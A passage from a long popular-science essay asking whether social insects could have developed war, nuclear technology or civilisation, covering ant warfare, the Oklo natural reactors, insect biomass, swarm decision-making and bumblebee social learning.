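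Examples like these are suggestive, but there are so many ant species that some would probably fit each law anyway. A controlled experiment is better evidence. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham set a fixed number of Australian meat ants, which are large and strong, against increasing numbers of Argentine ants. They ran the battles in simple arenas and in complex ones that broke up the fighting. Fewer meat ants died in the complex arenas, as Lanchester's laws predict.

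Lanchester's equations leave out motives, orders and fear, which is why they can apply to ants. For the same reason, a good fit is very weak evidence that ant wars and human wars are alike in other ways.

### What the word "war" brings with it

Whitfield distrusts the language of war and empire in writing about ants because he finds it almost irresistible. He thinks what people see in ants reflects the people more than the ants. One American eugenicist, for example, used the Argentine ant to argue for immigration control. Whitfield's concern is close to Desmond and Haslam's complaint about intelligence, and the same reply works, since the ants at the San Diego border would go on killing each other even if everyone lost interest in it.

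But someone who hears "war" will naturally infer things that the definition doesn't contain, and for ants most of those inferences are false:

- Ants have no leaders. The queen lays eggs and commands nobody. Workers respond to scents and to the ants they meet.
- They declare no aims. Gordon goes further and denies that a colony has any central purpose, since no ant has any sense of the colony's goals or condition.
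- They make no weapons. Stings, jaws and acid sprays are parts of the body. The nearest thing to an exception is *Dorymyrmex bicolor*, an Arizona species that drops small stones on its enemies' heads, but the ants find the stones and don't shape them.
- They make no treaties or alliances. Weaver ant colonies may leave an unoccupied strip between their territories, which has some of the effect of an agreed border. Neither side has promised anything, though, so neither can break its word.

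Adult ants also almost never join another colony, because their scent marks them for life as members of their own. Moffett concludes that a colony cannot end a war the way human empires often have, by absorbing the defeated adults.

Gordon's more serious worry is that a misleading word can keep scientists from seeing better explanations. *Task Allocation and the Logic of Research Questions* describes her objection to the term "division of labor" for ants, because it implies specialists. She preferred "task allocation", which leaves open whether the same ant does different jobs at different times. In *Ants at Work* (American Scientist, 2000), the reviewer of her earlier book thought she was attacking views that no ant biologist held. Perhaps so, but the term can still lead biologists to look for specialists, even if they don't believe in ant generals.

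"Slavery" fits ants much less well than "war" does. Some ants carry off the young of other colonies, and the captives grow up to forage, clean and raise brood for the raiders. Haskell (2012), in *Parasitic ants, unwise language, and a little glimpse of Darwin*, objects to calling this slave-making, partly because it borrows the name of a human atrocity. The term is also inaccurate if slavery means making captives work against their will. Ants learn which colony they belong to from the chemicals around them as they grow up, so the captives treat the raiders' nest as their own, and the raiders don't have to force them to work or stop them from leaving. A closer comparison is a cuckoo tricking a warbler into feeding the cuckoo's chick.

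MacQueen and Slee defend the comparison with slavery because the raiding ants take labour by violence, sometimes from their own species. They admit, though, that ownership probably has no clear meaning among ants. The biologist Joan Herbers proposed the term "pirate ants" instead, but according to Myrmecological News Blog's *Problematic terminology in Myrmecology*, it didn't catch on.

MacQueen and Slee also make a stronger claim, that war is a single system which evolved convergently in ants and humans. They compare it to the city, which arose independently in Mexico and Spain, so Cortés could recognise palaces, markets and law courts when he arrived. But the Mexicans and the Spaniards were the same species, with the same kind of brain. The similarity between their cities is much more like that between short-legged lizards on different Caribbean islands than that between the eyes of octopuses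 and vertebrates. It shows that humans in similar conditions build similar things, but not whether ants and humans came to war by anything like the same process.

### A reactor that nobody built

The entomologists Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson once joked that ants with nuclear weapons would probably end the world within a week. A reader's review on LibraryThing traces the line to their 1994 book, *Journey to the Ants*. In a passage from the book quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, they describe organised conflict between colonies of the same species as "far more frequent than human war."

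Honeypot ants' tournaments and wood ants' summer peace suggest that the joke is a little unfair. It also leaves out how ants would get nuclear weapons. Ants' acid sprays evolved by natural selection, which can improve a weapon as long as each small change is useful, as slightly stronger acid is. A bomb is different because it needs a critical mass (enough nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction), and a lump of uranium slightly below that mass would be of no use to an ant.

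Whether nuclear technology is a human category depends on which part of it we define. The physical process is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction continues. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Water helps by slowing the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235.

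Nuclear reactors can form without any technology. About two billion years ago, natural reactors ran in uranium ore at what is now the Oklo mine in Gabon, using up some of the uranium-235. In 1972, analysts at a French nuclear-fuel plant noticed that uranium from the mine contained about 0.717% uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720%. Some of the ore had far less, and investigators also found distinctive products of nuclear fission in the rock.

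They could run because uranium was different then. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 704 million years, while uranium-238 has one of 4.47 billion, so the share of uranium-235 falls over time. To work out the ratio of the two at a time $t$ in the past, one doubles the present amount of each once for every half-life that has gone by:

$$\left(\frac{^{235}\mathrm{U}}{^{238}\mathrm{U}}\right)_{\text{then}}=\frac{0.72}{99.28}\times\frac{2^{t/0.704}}{2^{t/4.47}}$$

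where $t$ is in billions of years. Two billion years is about 2.84 half-lives of uranium-235, so there was 7.2 times as much of it as there is today. It is only 0.45 of a half-life of uranium-238, so there was 1.36 times as much of that. The ratio was therefore about 5.3 times its present value, or 0.038, which makes uranium-235 about 3.7% of the total. Engineers today enrich uranium to between 3% and 5% for reactors that use ordinary water. At Oklo the ore was already rich enough, and groundwater did the job of slowing the neutrons.

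The reactors regulated themselves. As the rock heated, water boiled away. Without it, the neutrons moved too fast to keep the reaction going, so it stopped until the rock cooled and water returned. Alexander Meshik and colleagues later worked out from xenon trapped in the minerals that one reactor had run for about half an hour at a time, with pauses of around two and a half hours. This went on for hundreds of thousands of years.

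The first nuclear reactors on Earth started without any mind involved, though bacteria probably helped. Photosynthetic bacteria had put oxygen into the air not long before, by geological standards. Uranium dissolves readily in water that contains oxygen, so flowing water could then collect it in one place.

Nobody would call those bacteria nuclear engineers, and the reason has nothing to do with their not being human. Nuclear technology, in the sense relevant here, means that a species brings about and controls nuclear reactions by using knowledge it has accumulated about them. An octopus or a colony of termites could satisfy that definition. So far only humans do. Oklo shows that the raw materials and the physics don't depend on us, but it gives no reason to expect another lineage to discover them. (An insect civilisation of 100 million years ago would have found uranium barely richer than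 ours, at about 0.78% uranium-235.)

### Measures of dominance

Dominance is easier to define without reference to humans than war or nuclear technology, but it is the hardest of the three to give a single definition. Which lineage is dominant depends on whether we measure numbers, total weight, how long the lineage has lasted, its effects on ecosystems, or its power over other species.

Whitfield puts the number of living ants at 20 quadrillion, about 2.5 million for every person. Schultheiss and colleagues reached this figure by gathering most of the published counts of ants in leaf litter and scaling them up by habitat (Fayle and Klimes, 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*). The samples covered a little over 26,800 square metres, less than four football pitches, so the global total is uncertain. Hölldobler and Wilson's older figure was much lower. In *Stinging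 the Dinosaurs*, they imagined visitors from space finding one quadrillion social creatures a million years ago, one-twentieth of the new count for ants alone.

Number is a poor measure of dominance, however, because it favors small animals. Soil mites and springtails outnumber ants several hundred times over, yet few people would call them dominant. Biomass, the total weight of living material, corrects for this. Schultheiss and colleagues put ants at about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals together but only a fifth of the figure for humans. An older claim that ants weigh as much as people, which Discover's *E. O. Wilson Says Ants Live in Humanlike Civilizations* repeats, now looks wrong, though it may once have been right. A fifth of today's population is about 1.6 billion people, roughly the number alive in 1900, so if ant biomass has stayed the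 same, humans overtook ants only around then.

| | Ants | Termites | Bacteria | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number alive | About 20 quadrillion | No reliable count | About $10^{30}$ | About 8 billion |
| Biomass, in million tonnes of carbon | 12 | Roughly 40 | 70,000 | 60 |
| Age | At least 113 million years | 140 to 150 million years | At least 3.5 billion years | 300,000 years |
| Farming | More than 50 million years | Roughly 30 million years | – | 12,000 years |

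(The biomass of humans and bacteria comes from a 2018 census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo. The termite figure follows from a 2023 estimate by Rosenberg and colleagues, and could be out by a factor of two.)

The columns aren't quite comparable, because one covers a single species of ape and the other an entire family of insects. Ants have roughly 15,000 named species, so an average ant species contains about 800 tonnes of carbon. Humans contain 75,000 times as much. Humans are therefore remarkable when compared species by species, but someone comparing lineages might reasonably set ants against all primates or all mammals. People and livestock make up most of the present weight of mammals.

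Insects have lasted far longer than humans, but not nearly as long as bacteria. Some molecular estimates place the origin of ants as early as 168 million years ago, according to *The response of ants to climate change*, well before the oldest known ant fossil. But ants were a modest presence for much of that time. Hölldobler and Wilson suggest that social insects have dominated most land habitats, in biomass and ecological impact, for at least 50 million years. Even that is more than 150 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

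Farming is an especially striking example of something insects did before humans. More than 200 species of ant in the Americas farm, in the sense that they grow another species, tend it and harvest it for food. Leafcutters cut pieces of leaf, carry them to underground chambers and grow fungus on them. They manure the fungus, weed it and remove growths that would harm it. MacQueen and Slee date this kind of farming to more than 50 million years ago, over 4,000 times as long as humans have farmed. Schultz and colleagues, in *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (2024), put its beginning at about 66 million years ago. They connect it with the end-Cretaceous asteroid impact, which made room for large mammals and also temporarily blocked photosynthesis, leaving a great deal of dead material for fungi to live on.

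Other ants keep aphids and similar insects for their sugary secretions. The ants protect these insects from predators, build shelters for them and move them to fresh plants. One Malaysian *Dolichoderus* species migrates with the insects it keeps. Some African and Asian termites also grow fungus, a behavior that evolved independently of the ants.

Ecological effects are harder to rank because they have no common unit. Ants turn over soil, disperse seeds and eat large numbers of other insects, and termites break down dead wood. Humans have had a much larger effect in a much shorter time by changing the climate and converting more than a third of ice-free land to farming. Bacteria made the air breathable and recycle the nutrients that everything else lives on, so ants and humans would soon die out without them, though most bacteria would be unaffected if humans disappeared.

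Whitfield warns against confusing impact with control when measuring power over other species, the measure on which humans seem certain to win. Argentine ants have wiped out native ants in much of California. Horned lizards there lived on the larger native ants and now go hungry, apparently because they don't recognise the tiny newcomers as food. In South Africa, Argentine ants have made it harder for some native plants to reproduce, because they eat the fatty part of the seeds without burying the rest. None of this is control, because nothing in an ant colony is trying to get rid of lizards or plants.

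Humans cause many extinctions by accident too, but they can also deliberately target a species. They eradicated smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest by learning how each disease spread and cooperating for decades. No insect colony has done anything similar. But this power has limits. Red fire ants cost the United States billions of dollars a year, and New Zealand is the only country to have kept them from spreading. The ants needed human ships to cross the oceans and reach their present range.

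Social insects outnumber humans, have existed for longer and have farmed for longer. Ants and termites together have nearly as much biomass as humans, and may have had much more until the last century or so. Humans affect the planet faster and more widely, and have more deliberate control over other species. Asking whether insects could have become dominant "instead" only makes sense if dominance means deliberate control or something else that depends on technology, because by the other measures insects became dominant tens of millions of years before humans existed. Ants and termites already dominated the land when apes evolved, and one ape lineage still developed science.

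## How much can an insect colony work out?

No ant understands any physics, but neither does any neuron in a physicist's brain. So the question for a colony is how far its abilities go beyond those of its members. Biologists can now answer this in some detail for a few problems, including finding a short path and choosing a home. (Desmond and Haslam might not call this intelligence, but the colony still gets its food.)

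### Trails and traces

An ant that finds food can lay a pheromone trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail, and those that find food add their own pheromone, which attracts more ants. Meanwhile, the pheromone evaporates. Suppose 20 ants pass each minute, each adding one unit, and a tenth of the trail evaporates every minute. The trail levels off at 200 units, where it loses as much as it gains. When the food runs out and the ants stop adding pheromone, half the trail disappears in about seven minutes. So although no ant keeps count, a strong trail is a fairly reliable sign of recent food.

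In 1989 Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues showed that trails can also pick out a short route. They joined a nest of Argentine ants to some food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. The first ants chose a branch at random. Those on the short branch got back sooner, so pheromone built up faster there, and most of the traffic soon moved onto it. For two branches of equal length, Deneubourg's group found that the next ant's chance of going left is roughly

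$$P(\text{left})=\frac{(20+L)^2}{(20+L)^2+(20+R)^2}$$

where $L$ ants have already gone left and $R$ have gone right. After 10 ants have gone left and 5 right, the next ant goes left 59% of the time. After 100 and 50 it does so 75% of the time, even though the ratio is the same. A lead that began by chance therefore tends to grow, and this can go wrong. When the researchers added the short branch only after the ants had a trail along the long one, most of them stuck with the long one.

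Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Workers respond to traces that earlier work left in their surroundings, so they don't have to meet or remember what they did. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 for the way termites build. A termite is more likely to drop a pellet of mud where other pellets already lie, so small heaps grow into pillars without any termite having a picture of the finished nest. There is still some disagreement about the cue, which could be a pheromone in the mud or the shape and dampness of the surface. In a review of collective behaviour, Couzin (2009) argues that processes like these, in which information builds up and decays, have a lot in common with those among neurons.

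### How a swarm chooses a home

The comparison with neurons is most precise for honeybees. In late spring a strong colony divides, and the old queen leaves with up to 10,000 workers. They hang from a branch for a few days while several hundred scouts look for a new home. A bad choice can kill the colony, since a small cavity may not hold enough honey for the winter.

A scout that finds a suitable hollow flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of the site, and the length of each waggling run indicates the distance. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino explain in American Scientist (2006) that scouts also dance more for better sites. After her first visit to an excellent site, a scout may perform 100 or more dance circuits. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it themselves.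 Each scout dances less after every trip and eventually stops, however good the site is. Scouts vary enormously in how much they dance for the same site, and most see only one site, so hardly any bee can compare two.

Seeley and his colleagues found evidence that scouts know the choice is over through quorum sensing, in which individuals act once they detect enough others in the same place. Scouts don't seem to wait until all the dancers agree, since swarms sometimes took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for two different places. The researchers took swarms to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and therefore almost no natural homes for bees. Swarms there began preparing to fly once about 15 scouts were visible together at one nest box. Since scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, that means roughly 150 were visiting the box.

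To test the idea, the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out and delayed a quorum at any one box. The swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. If the scouts had been waiting for the dancers to agree on a location, the extra boxes should have made little difference, because all five were in the same location.

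Swarms are also good at choosing. The researchers offered each swarm one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. Nearly every swarm chose the large box, although the scouts never found it first. As more bees visited the large box, fewer visited the others.

Seeley and colleagues (2011) found that part of the reason is a "stop signal", a brief buzz that one bee gives while butting another with her head. They gave swarms a choice of two identical boxes and marked the scouts pink or yellow according to which box they visited. Before a swarm had chosen, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts who had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts who had visited the same one. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but several often do. With two boxes, 66% of dancers received at least one stop signal before the decision, compared with 26% when there was only one box. Once a swarm had chosen,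 the signals went to dancers for both boxes, which probably helps to bring all the scouts back before the swarm leaves.

### A small difference becomes a decision

An invented example shows what the stop signals do. Imagine 300 scouts choosing between site A and site B, where A is 5% better. Ten scouts support each site at the start, and a site wins when it has 150 supporters. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of all scouts that support A and B, and let $u$ be the share that support neither. In each round:

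- Each supporter of B recruits $u$ new scouts on average, and each supporter of A recruits $1.05u$.
- A fifth of the supporters of each site drop out.
- Stop signals silence each of A's supporters with probability $b$, and each of B's with probability $a$.

So the shares in the next round are

$$a_{\text{next}}=a(1+1.05u-0.2-b), \qquad b_{\text{next}}=b(1+u-0.2-a)$$

To see what happens without stop signals, one deletes the last term in each bracket.

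| Round | With stop signals: A | With stop signals: B | Without: A | Without: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 64 | 57 | 76 | 69 |
| 8 | 98 | 65 | 130 | 111 |
| 12 | 133 | 40 | 133 | 109 |
| 14 | 166 | 22 | 134 | 108 |

With stop signals, A wins in round 14. Without them, A gains scouts faster at first but needs more than 40 rounds to win. Its gains almost stop once few scouts are uncommitted, because its small advantage in recruiting then hardly matters.

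Stop signals remove the same number of scouts from each side. After round 8, each side loses about 21, which is 22% of A's supporters but 33% of B's. The side that is behind therefore loses a larger share of its supporters, falls further behind, and then loses an even larger share. The scouts who leave B can then be recruited again, and most of them end up supporting A.

The same process can also magnify a mistake. When 45% of the scouts are uncommitted, a lead of about seven scouts for B, the worse site, would outweigh A's advantage in quality, and the swarm would tend to pick B. That does little harm when the sites differ by 5%. When the difference is large, as between the 15-litre and 40-litre boxes, B would be much less likely to win by chance.

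In a more realistic model, scouts also discover sites independently. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, assume that scouts find and recruit to a site of value $v$ at a rate of $v$, and abandon it at a rate of $1/v$. Two sites of equal value can then hold each other in a stable deadlock. Stop signals break it only if their rate is above

$$\sigma^*=\frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2}$$

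This comes to 3.6 for two sites of value 2, and 1.7 for two sites of value 3. A swarm that uses stop signals at a rate of 2 would therefore stay deadlocked between the two poorer sites, leaving some scouts free to find something better. If the choice were between the two better sites, the swarm would quickly pick one at random. Both responses are sensible, and no bee has to know which situation the swarm is in.

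### How similar is this to a brain?

In the standard models of decisions in brains, populations of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for different options, and the first population to reach a threshold determines the choice. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* describes the best known of these, the drift-diffusion model, which keeps a single running total $L$ of the evidence for one option over another:

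$$L(t+\Delta t)=L(t)+\delta\,\Delta t+\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the average strength of the evidence and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The decision comes when $L$ reaches an upper or a lower threshold. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the thresholds are at 5 and −5, the decision favors the better option 73% of the time. With thresholds at 10 and −10, it does so 88% of the time but takes about 3.3 times as long. A swarm's quorum is a threshold of this kind, so evolution could trade speed against accuracy by changing the number of scouts required.

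Other models of the brain add leakage, so that old evidence fades, and inhibition between the competing populations. In a swarm, scouts dropping out has the same effect as leakage, and their stop signals have the same effect as inhibition. Seeley and colleagues are tempted to think that both systems ended up with this design because it is so reliable. That would be an impressive case of convergence, and better supported than most claims about animal minds, because researchers have observed the mechanism directly in bees. The match isn't perfect, though. Pais and colleagues found that their swarm model falls short of the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy, at least with the settings they tried.

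Colonies can also choose better than their individual members. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, describe an ant species in which lone ants make worse choices when they have more nest sites to consider, while colonies are much less affected.

But a brain can use the same machinery for new problems. Monkeys can learn to use it to judge dots drifting across a screen, which no wild monkey has needed to do. Evolution has fixed both the kind of options a swarm considers and the standards it judges them by. A swarm is very good at choosing a hollow tree by volume and entrance size, but there is no evidence that it could learn to choose anything else this way.

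### Ants and people move the same load

A group's intelligence is hard to compare with that of its members because the two usually face different problems. A neuron, for example, never has to do anything that a brain does. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025, published online December 2024) avoided this difficulty in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* by using a puzzle they could build at any size. The solver had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only if the solver turns it in a particular sequence, and the most obvious first move, pushing the long end in, is wrong.

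In the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), longhorn crazy ants, each 3 millimetres long, worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. They took part because the load smelled like food. Humans worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26, holding the load by handles that measured how hard each person pulled. Some human groups had to work without speaking or gesturing, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. They could then communicate only roughly as the ants did in this puzzle, mostly by feeling which way others were pulling the load.

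Giancotti's *My Notes on* gives the study's success rates. The human rates are for solving the puzzle in under 13 attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the ants' rates.

| Solvers | Success |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very few |
| About 7 ants | About half |
| About 80 ants | All, given enough tries |
| Single people | About 60% |
| Groups of people, silent | About 17% |
| Groups of people, talking | About 75% |

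Large groups of ants therefore did far better than single ants, while people did far worse in silent groups than alone. Humans still did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones, so some headlines were wrong to conclude that ants are smarter than humans. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, said in Nautilus' *The collective power of ants* that one person finds the puzzle easier than a big group of ants does.

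The ants' improvement seems to need only two rules. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds it loses its bearings and pulls in whatever direction the load is already going. Dreyer and colleagues' simulation of these rules closely matched the real ants. If all the ants pull equally hard, a newcomer supplies a seventh of the force in a group of seven but only an eightieth in a group of 80. So a large group keeps moving in the same direction for longer, and the load slides along a wall until it comes to an opening. In effect, the group has a memory of its direction that no single ant has. The institute's description of the ants as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner" is misleading, because no ant calculates anything.

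The silent people mostly understood the puzzle, which may have been part of the trouble. Each of them could see several possible moves but couldn't argue for a clever one, so they settled on the move they expected everyone else to choose, which was usually the obvious one. Talking fixed this but required long discussions before each attempt. Even so, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that the talking groups did about as well as their average member and worse than their best one. But the experiment left out most of what makes human groups powerful, including pen and paper, a week to think, and books by people who have already solved the problem.

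A group of 80,000 ants would probably do no better, because more ants make the group more persistent, and persistence only helps up to a point. National Geographic (2015), covering earlier research on the same species, reports that very small groups of carriers pull in different directions and get nowhere, while groups that are too large can't get around obstacles. Averaging also has diminishing returns. Weaver ants carrying a load seem to average their separate opinions about where the nest is, according to *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants*. If their errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of ants, so a hundred ants are ten times as accurate as one, but it takes 10,000 to be a hundred times as accurate. Even an accurate direction doesn't help in a maze that requires moving away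 from the nest first.

Still, a few simple rules can produce surprising behaviour. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that while some crazy ants carry a large item home, others clear small debris from the path ahead, which helps the load arrive sooner. The ants that clear the path don't need to have met the load, so this apparent foresight is again a property of the group.

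### What one bee can learn from another

Rules like these change only as fast as the species evolves. Accumulating science also requires individuals to learn things and pass them on, and single insects are better at this than biologists used to think.

In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) trained one bumblebee in a colony to open a box of sugar solution in one of two ways. The behaviour spread, and the other bees kept to the trained bee's method even after discovering the alternative. But the box was easy enough that some bees in colonies without a trained demonstrator also learned to open it.

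The follow-up used a harder box, in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach the sugar. Moving the blue tab earned no reward. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave this box to two colonies for 12 days and to a third for 24 days, for three hours a day. No bee opened it, though one pushed the blue tab all the way once. Even training a demonstrator took two days, and the researchers had to put sugar under the blue tab at first and then gradually remove it.

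They then let 15 untrained bees forage beside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions. Five learned to open the box by themselves, although they had never received a reward for the first step.

Cumulative culture is the build-up of learned skills over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Many researchers had thought that only humans could learn from others skills too difficult to work out for themselves, and the experiment is good evidence against that. A bumblebee typically forages for about eight days, so 24 days was a generous trial. Bridges and colleagues admit that one bee in a million might still solve the box.

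The experiment is much weaker evidence that bumblebees could have cumulative culture. Humans supplied the difficult innovation by baiting the blue tab. It involved one skill and didn't test whether bees would improve that skill or maintain it in a colony.

There is also some doubt about whether the learners grasped two steps at all. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs separately, and others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had watched squeezers, and often followed so closely behind that they squeezed through too. They may have learned a single odd movement that ends in sugar. (The numbers are small. Ten of the 15 learners had squeezing demonstrators, so if the method made no difference, all five successes would still fall in that group about 8% of the time.)

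Wild bumblebees have little opportunity to build on one another's discoveries, because in temperate regions the colony dies each year and only young queens survive. Long-lived colonies can also forget. In *The interplay between maze complexity, colony size, learning and memory in ants*, Saar, Gilad and colleagues (2017) found that desert ants that had learned a maze were back to their original speed about two weeks later.

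### Do bigger societies produce bigger brains?

If living in large societies made insects cleverer, colonies might have been slowly evolving towards human-level intelligence. According to Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, mammals in larger groups need larger brains to keep track of allies, rivals and cheats. In monkeys, brain size does tend to increase with group size.

Farris and Schulmeister (2010) compared the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain most involved in learning and memory, in 22 species from the group that includes ants, bees and wasps. Yong (2015) reports in *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects* that they found large mushroom bodies evolved some 90 million years before large societies, so social life can't have caused the enlargement. The enlargement was associated with parasitism, in which a wasp lays its eggs in or on another insect. Being good at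 learning might even have made it easier for insects to evolve societies.

Once wasps had formed societies, social life seems to have shrunk their brains rather than enlarged them further. Sean O'Donnell and colleagues dissected the brains of queens and workers from 29 species, some solitary and some social, and found that species with larger colonies had smaller mushroom bodies. A likely reason, which Yong describes, is that an insect colony is usually one enormous family, so its members have little need to manage alliances or detect deception. They can also leave much of the problem-solving to the group. O'Donnell concedes that the size of a brain region is a crude measure of ability. But brain tissue uses a lot of energy, especially in an animal that flies, so the reduction is probably meaningful.

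*An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes Gronenberg and Riveros's suggestion that brains should grow as small societies become more complex, because each member still does many different jobs, and then shrink in large societies where members specialise. Some orchid bees fit the prediction for small societies. Females often live in groups of a mother and two daughters, and over her life one female may found a nest, guard it and hold a high or low rank. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* reports that females have relatively larger mushroom bodies than males, and speculates that this variety of roles is the reason.

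Large ant colonies also put fewer resources into each worker's body. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, used X-ray scans of 880 specimens, nearly all of them ants, to measure the cuticle, the tough outer layer that protects an insect. It makes up 6.6% to 35% of a worker's body volume, depending on the species. Workers in species with larger colonies had less cuticle for their body size. They weren't generally smaller, although smaller bodies would also have taken fewer resources to build.

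Models in which thinner cuticle leads to larger colonies fitted slightly better than models of the reverse, but the difference was too small to show which came first. Matte and colleagues think each probably encourages the other, since a colony can produce more workers when each takes fewer resources, and a worker in a big colony has more nestmates to protect it. Lineages with thinner cuticle also split into new species faster.

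A colony that puts less nitrogen into cuticle has more left for larger brains or additional workers. Matte and colleagues didn't measure brains, so they can't say how much goes to each, though O'Donnell's work on wasps suggests that larger brains are the less likely use.

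## What stands between an insect colony and a technological civilisation?

Fifty million years ago, social insects would have seemed good candidates to develop technology. Eusociality was already old by then, and ants were growing fungus long before apes existed. Termites build nests hundreds of times taller than themselves.

Insect colonies also evolved extensive division of labour. In *Caste and Division of Labor in Leaf-Cutter Ants*, Wilson (1980) identified 29 tasks in the colonies of one species, shared among at least seven castes. He chose that species because its system is among the most complex in ants, so these figures are probably close to the upper limit for ants. According to *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants*, colony sizes vary by a factor of more than a million, so ant societies have evolved at almost every scale. Because the members of a colony have few conflicting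 interests, an ant that discovers something usually gains by sharing it.

Ants may even have messages flexible enough to describe a place the listener has never visited. *The use of ideas of Information Theory for studying "language" and intelligence* (Ryabko and Reznikova, 2009) reviews experiments in which the only food for hungry wood ants was syrup at the end of one branch of a maze with up to six forks. The researchers put a scout on the syrup and let her walk home, where she touched antennae with her usual team of foragers. Meanwhile, the researchers swapped the maze for a clean copy without syrup, so the foragers would have no trail or smell to follow. They then removed the scout and let the foragers search.

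The teams found the right branch far more often than they would have by chance. When the researchers tested ants one at a time, those that had met the scout took 16 to 37 seconds on average, depending on the route, while those that hadn't took two to nine and a half minutes. The ants would need 126 different messages to cover every route in mazes of one to six forks.

Scouts also took less time to pass on regular routes, such as turning left every time, than irregular routes of the same length. Ryabko and Reznikova think the ants were compressing the message, though a regular route is also easier for the scout to remember. Only one or two scouts in a colony could manage routes with six forks, and nobody has decoded the signals. Still, if ants can do this, it's not obvious what they lacked to develop a technological civilisation.

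### Can a colony keep a record?

The science writer Michael Chorost thinks insect colonies lack the memory needed for a civilisation. In *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (2015), he argues that a civilisation needs language, and that language needs a large store of words and of facts about the conversation. The store must last, but it must also be easy to change so that speakers can keep up with events. Brains have synapses, the junctions between neurons, which stay in place but can become stronger or weaker. A colony relies on pheromone trails and wandering insects, so its information is lost once the insects disperse and the pheromone evaporates. Chorost concludes that physically separate units can't form a collective with high intelligence.

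As it stands, this argument would also rule out a human technological civilisation, because human brains are physically separate too. Human societies keep their knowledge in individual brains and in writing, and use language to move it between the two. Chorost avoids this counterexample by stipulating that each insect's brain is too small for serious thought, but then a good deal of the argument rests on brain size, and less of it on the separation between brains.

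Colonies can also keep information longer than a trail lasts. The World Economic Forum's *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony than you realised* (2019) compares ants with neurons and raises the question of whether a colony can remember. Red wood ants in Europe give some reason to think it can. They use the same foraging trails year after year, although they spend the winter inside the nest. In spring, old workers return to the trails they used before, and young workers go with them. The old workers soon die, and the young ones keep using the same trails.

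Harvester ant colonies live for 20 to 30 years, although their workers live for about one. When Deborah Gordon disturbed colonies, the older ones reacted more steadily than the younger ones, even though their workers were no older. The older colonies may have learned from experience, but they are also larger, and size alone might make them steadier.

Nests last longest of all. Radiocarbon dating by Hans Erens and colleagues (2015) showed that one large termite mound in the Congo was more than 2,000 years old. A nest does affect what later generations do, since its walls and tunnels determine where they walk and whom they meet. *Social Cognitive Maps, Swarm Perception and Distributed Search on Dynamic Landscapes* describes insects as writing their spatial memories into the environment, where mammals keep theirs in the brain. There are intermediate cases too. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in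 *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, note that pheromones evaporate at different rates in different species and for different tasks, so evolution can adjust how long a trail lasts. (A very durable trail has an obvious drawback, which is that ants will go on following it to food that has run out.)

So colonies do have lasting media, but they seem to lack a code for using them. A Sumerian clay tablet and a termite mound are both made of earth, and both can last for thousands of years. The marks on the tablet stand for barley or sheep by convention, and the same marks in another order would record something else. A heap of mud pellets makes a termite more likely to add another pellet, but she can't learn from it that there was a drought two summers ago, however long the heap lasts.

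Nothing physical prevents insects from having such a code. Ants already recognise nestmates by a mixture of waxy compounds on the skin. If a species could deposit ten such compounds separately and smell which ones were present, it would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, distinct marks, which is plenty for writing. It is harder to explain how such a code could get started among animals that have little information to pass on to next year's workers.

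### Larvae as neurons

Chorost imagines a way around his own objection. Most insects in a colony move around, but the larvae of bees and wasps stay in their cells, packed side by side. In his scenario, the larvae's feet and antennae push through the wax and touch those of their neighbours. If the larvae could send signals and adjust how strongly they respond to each one, the contacts would act like synapses.

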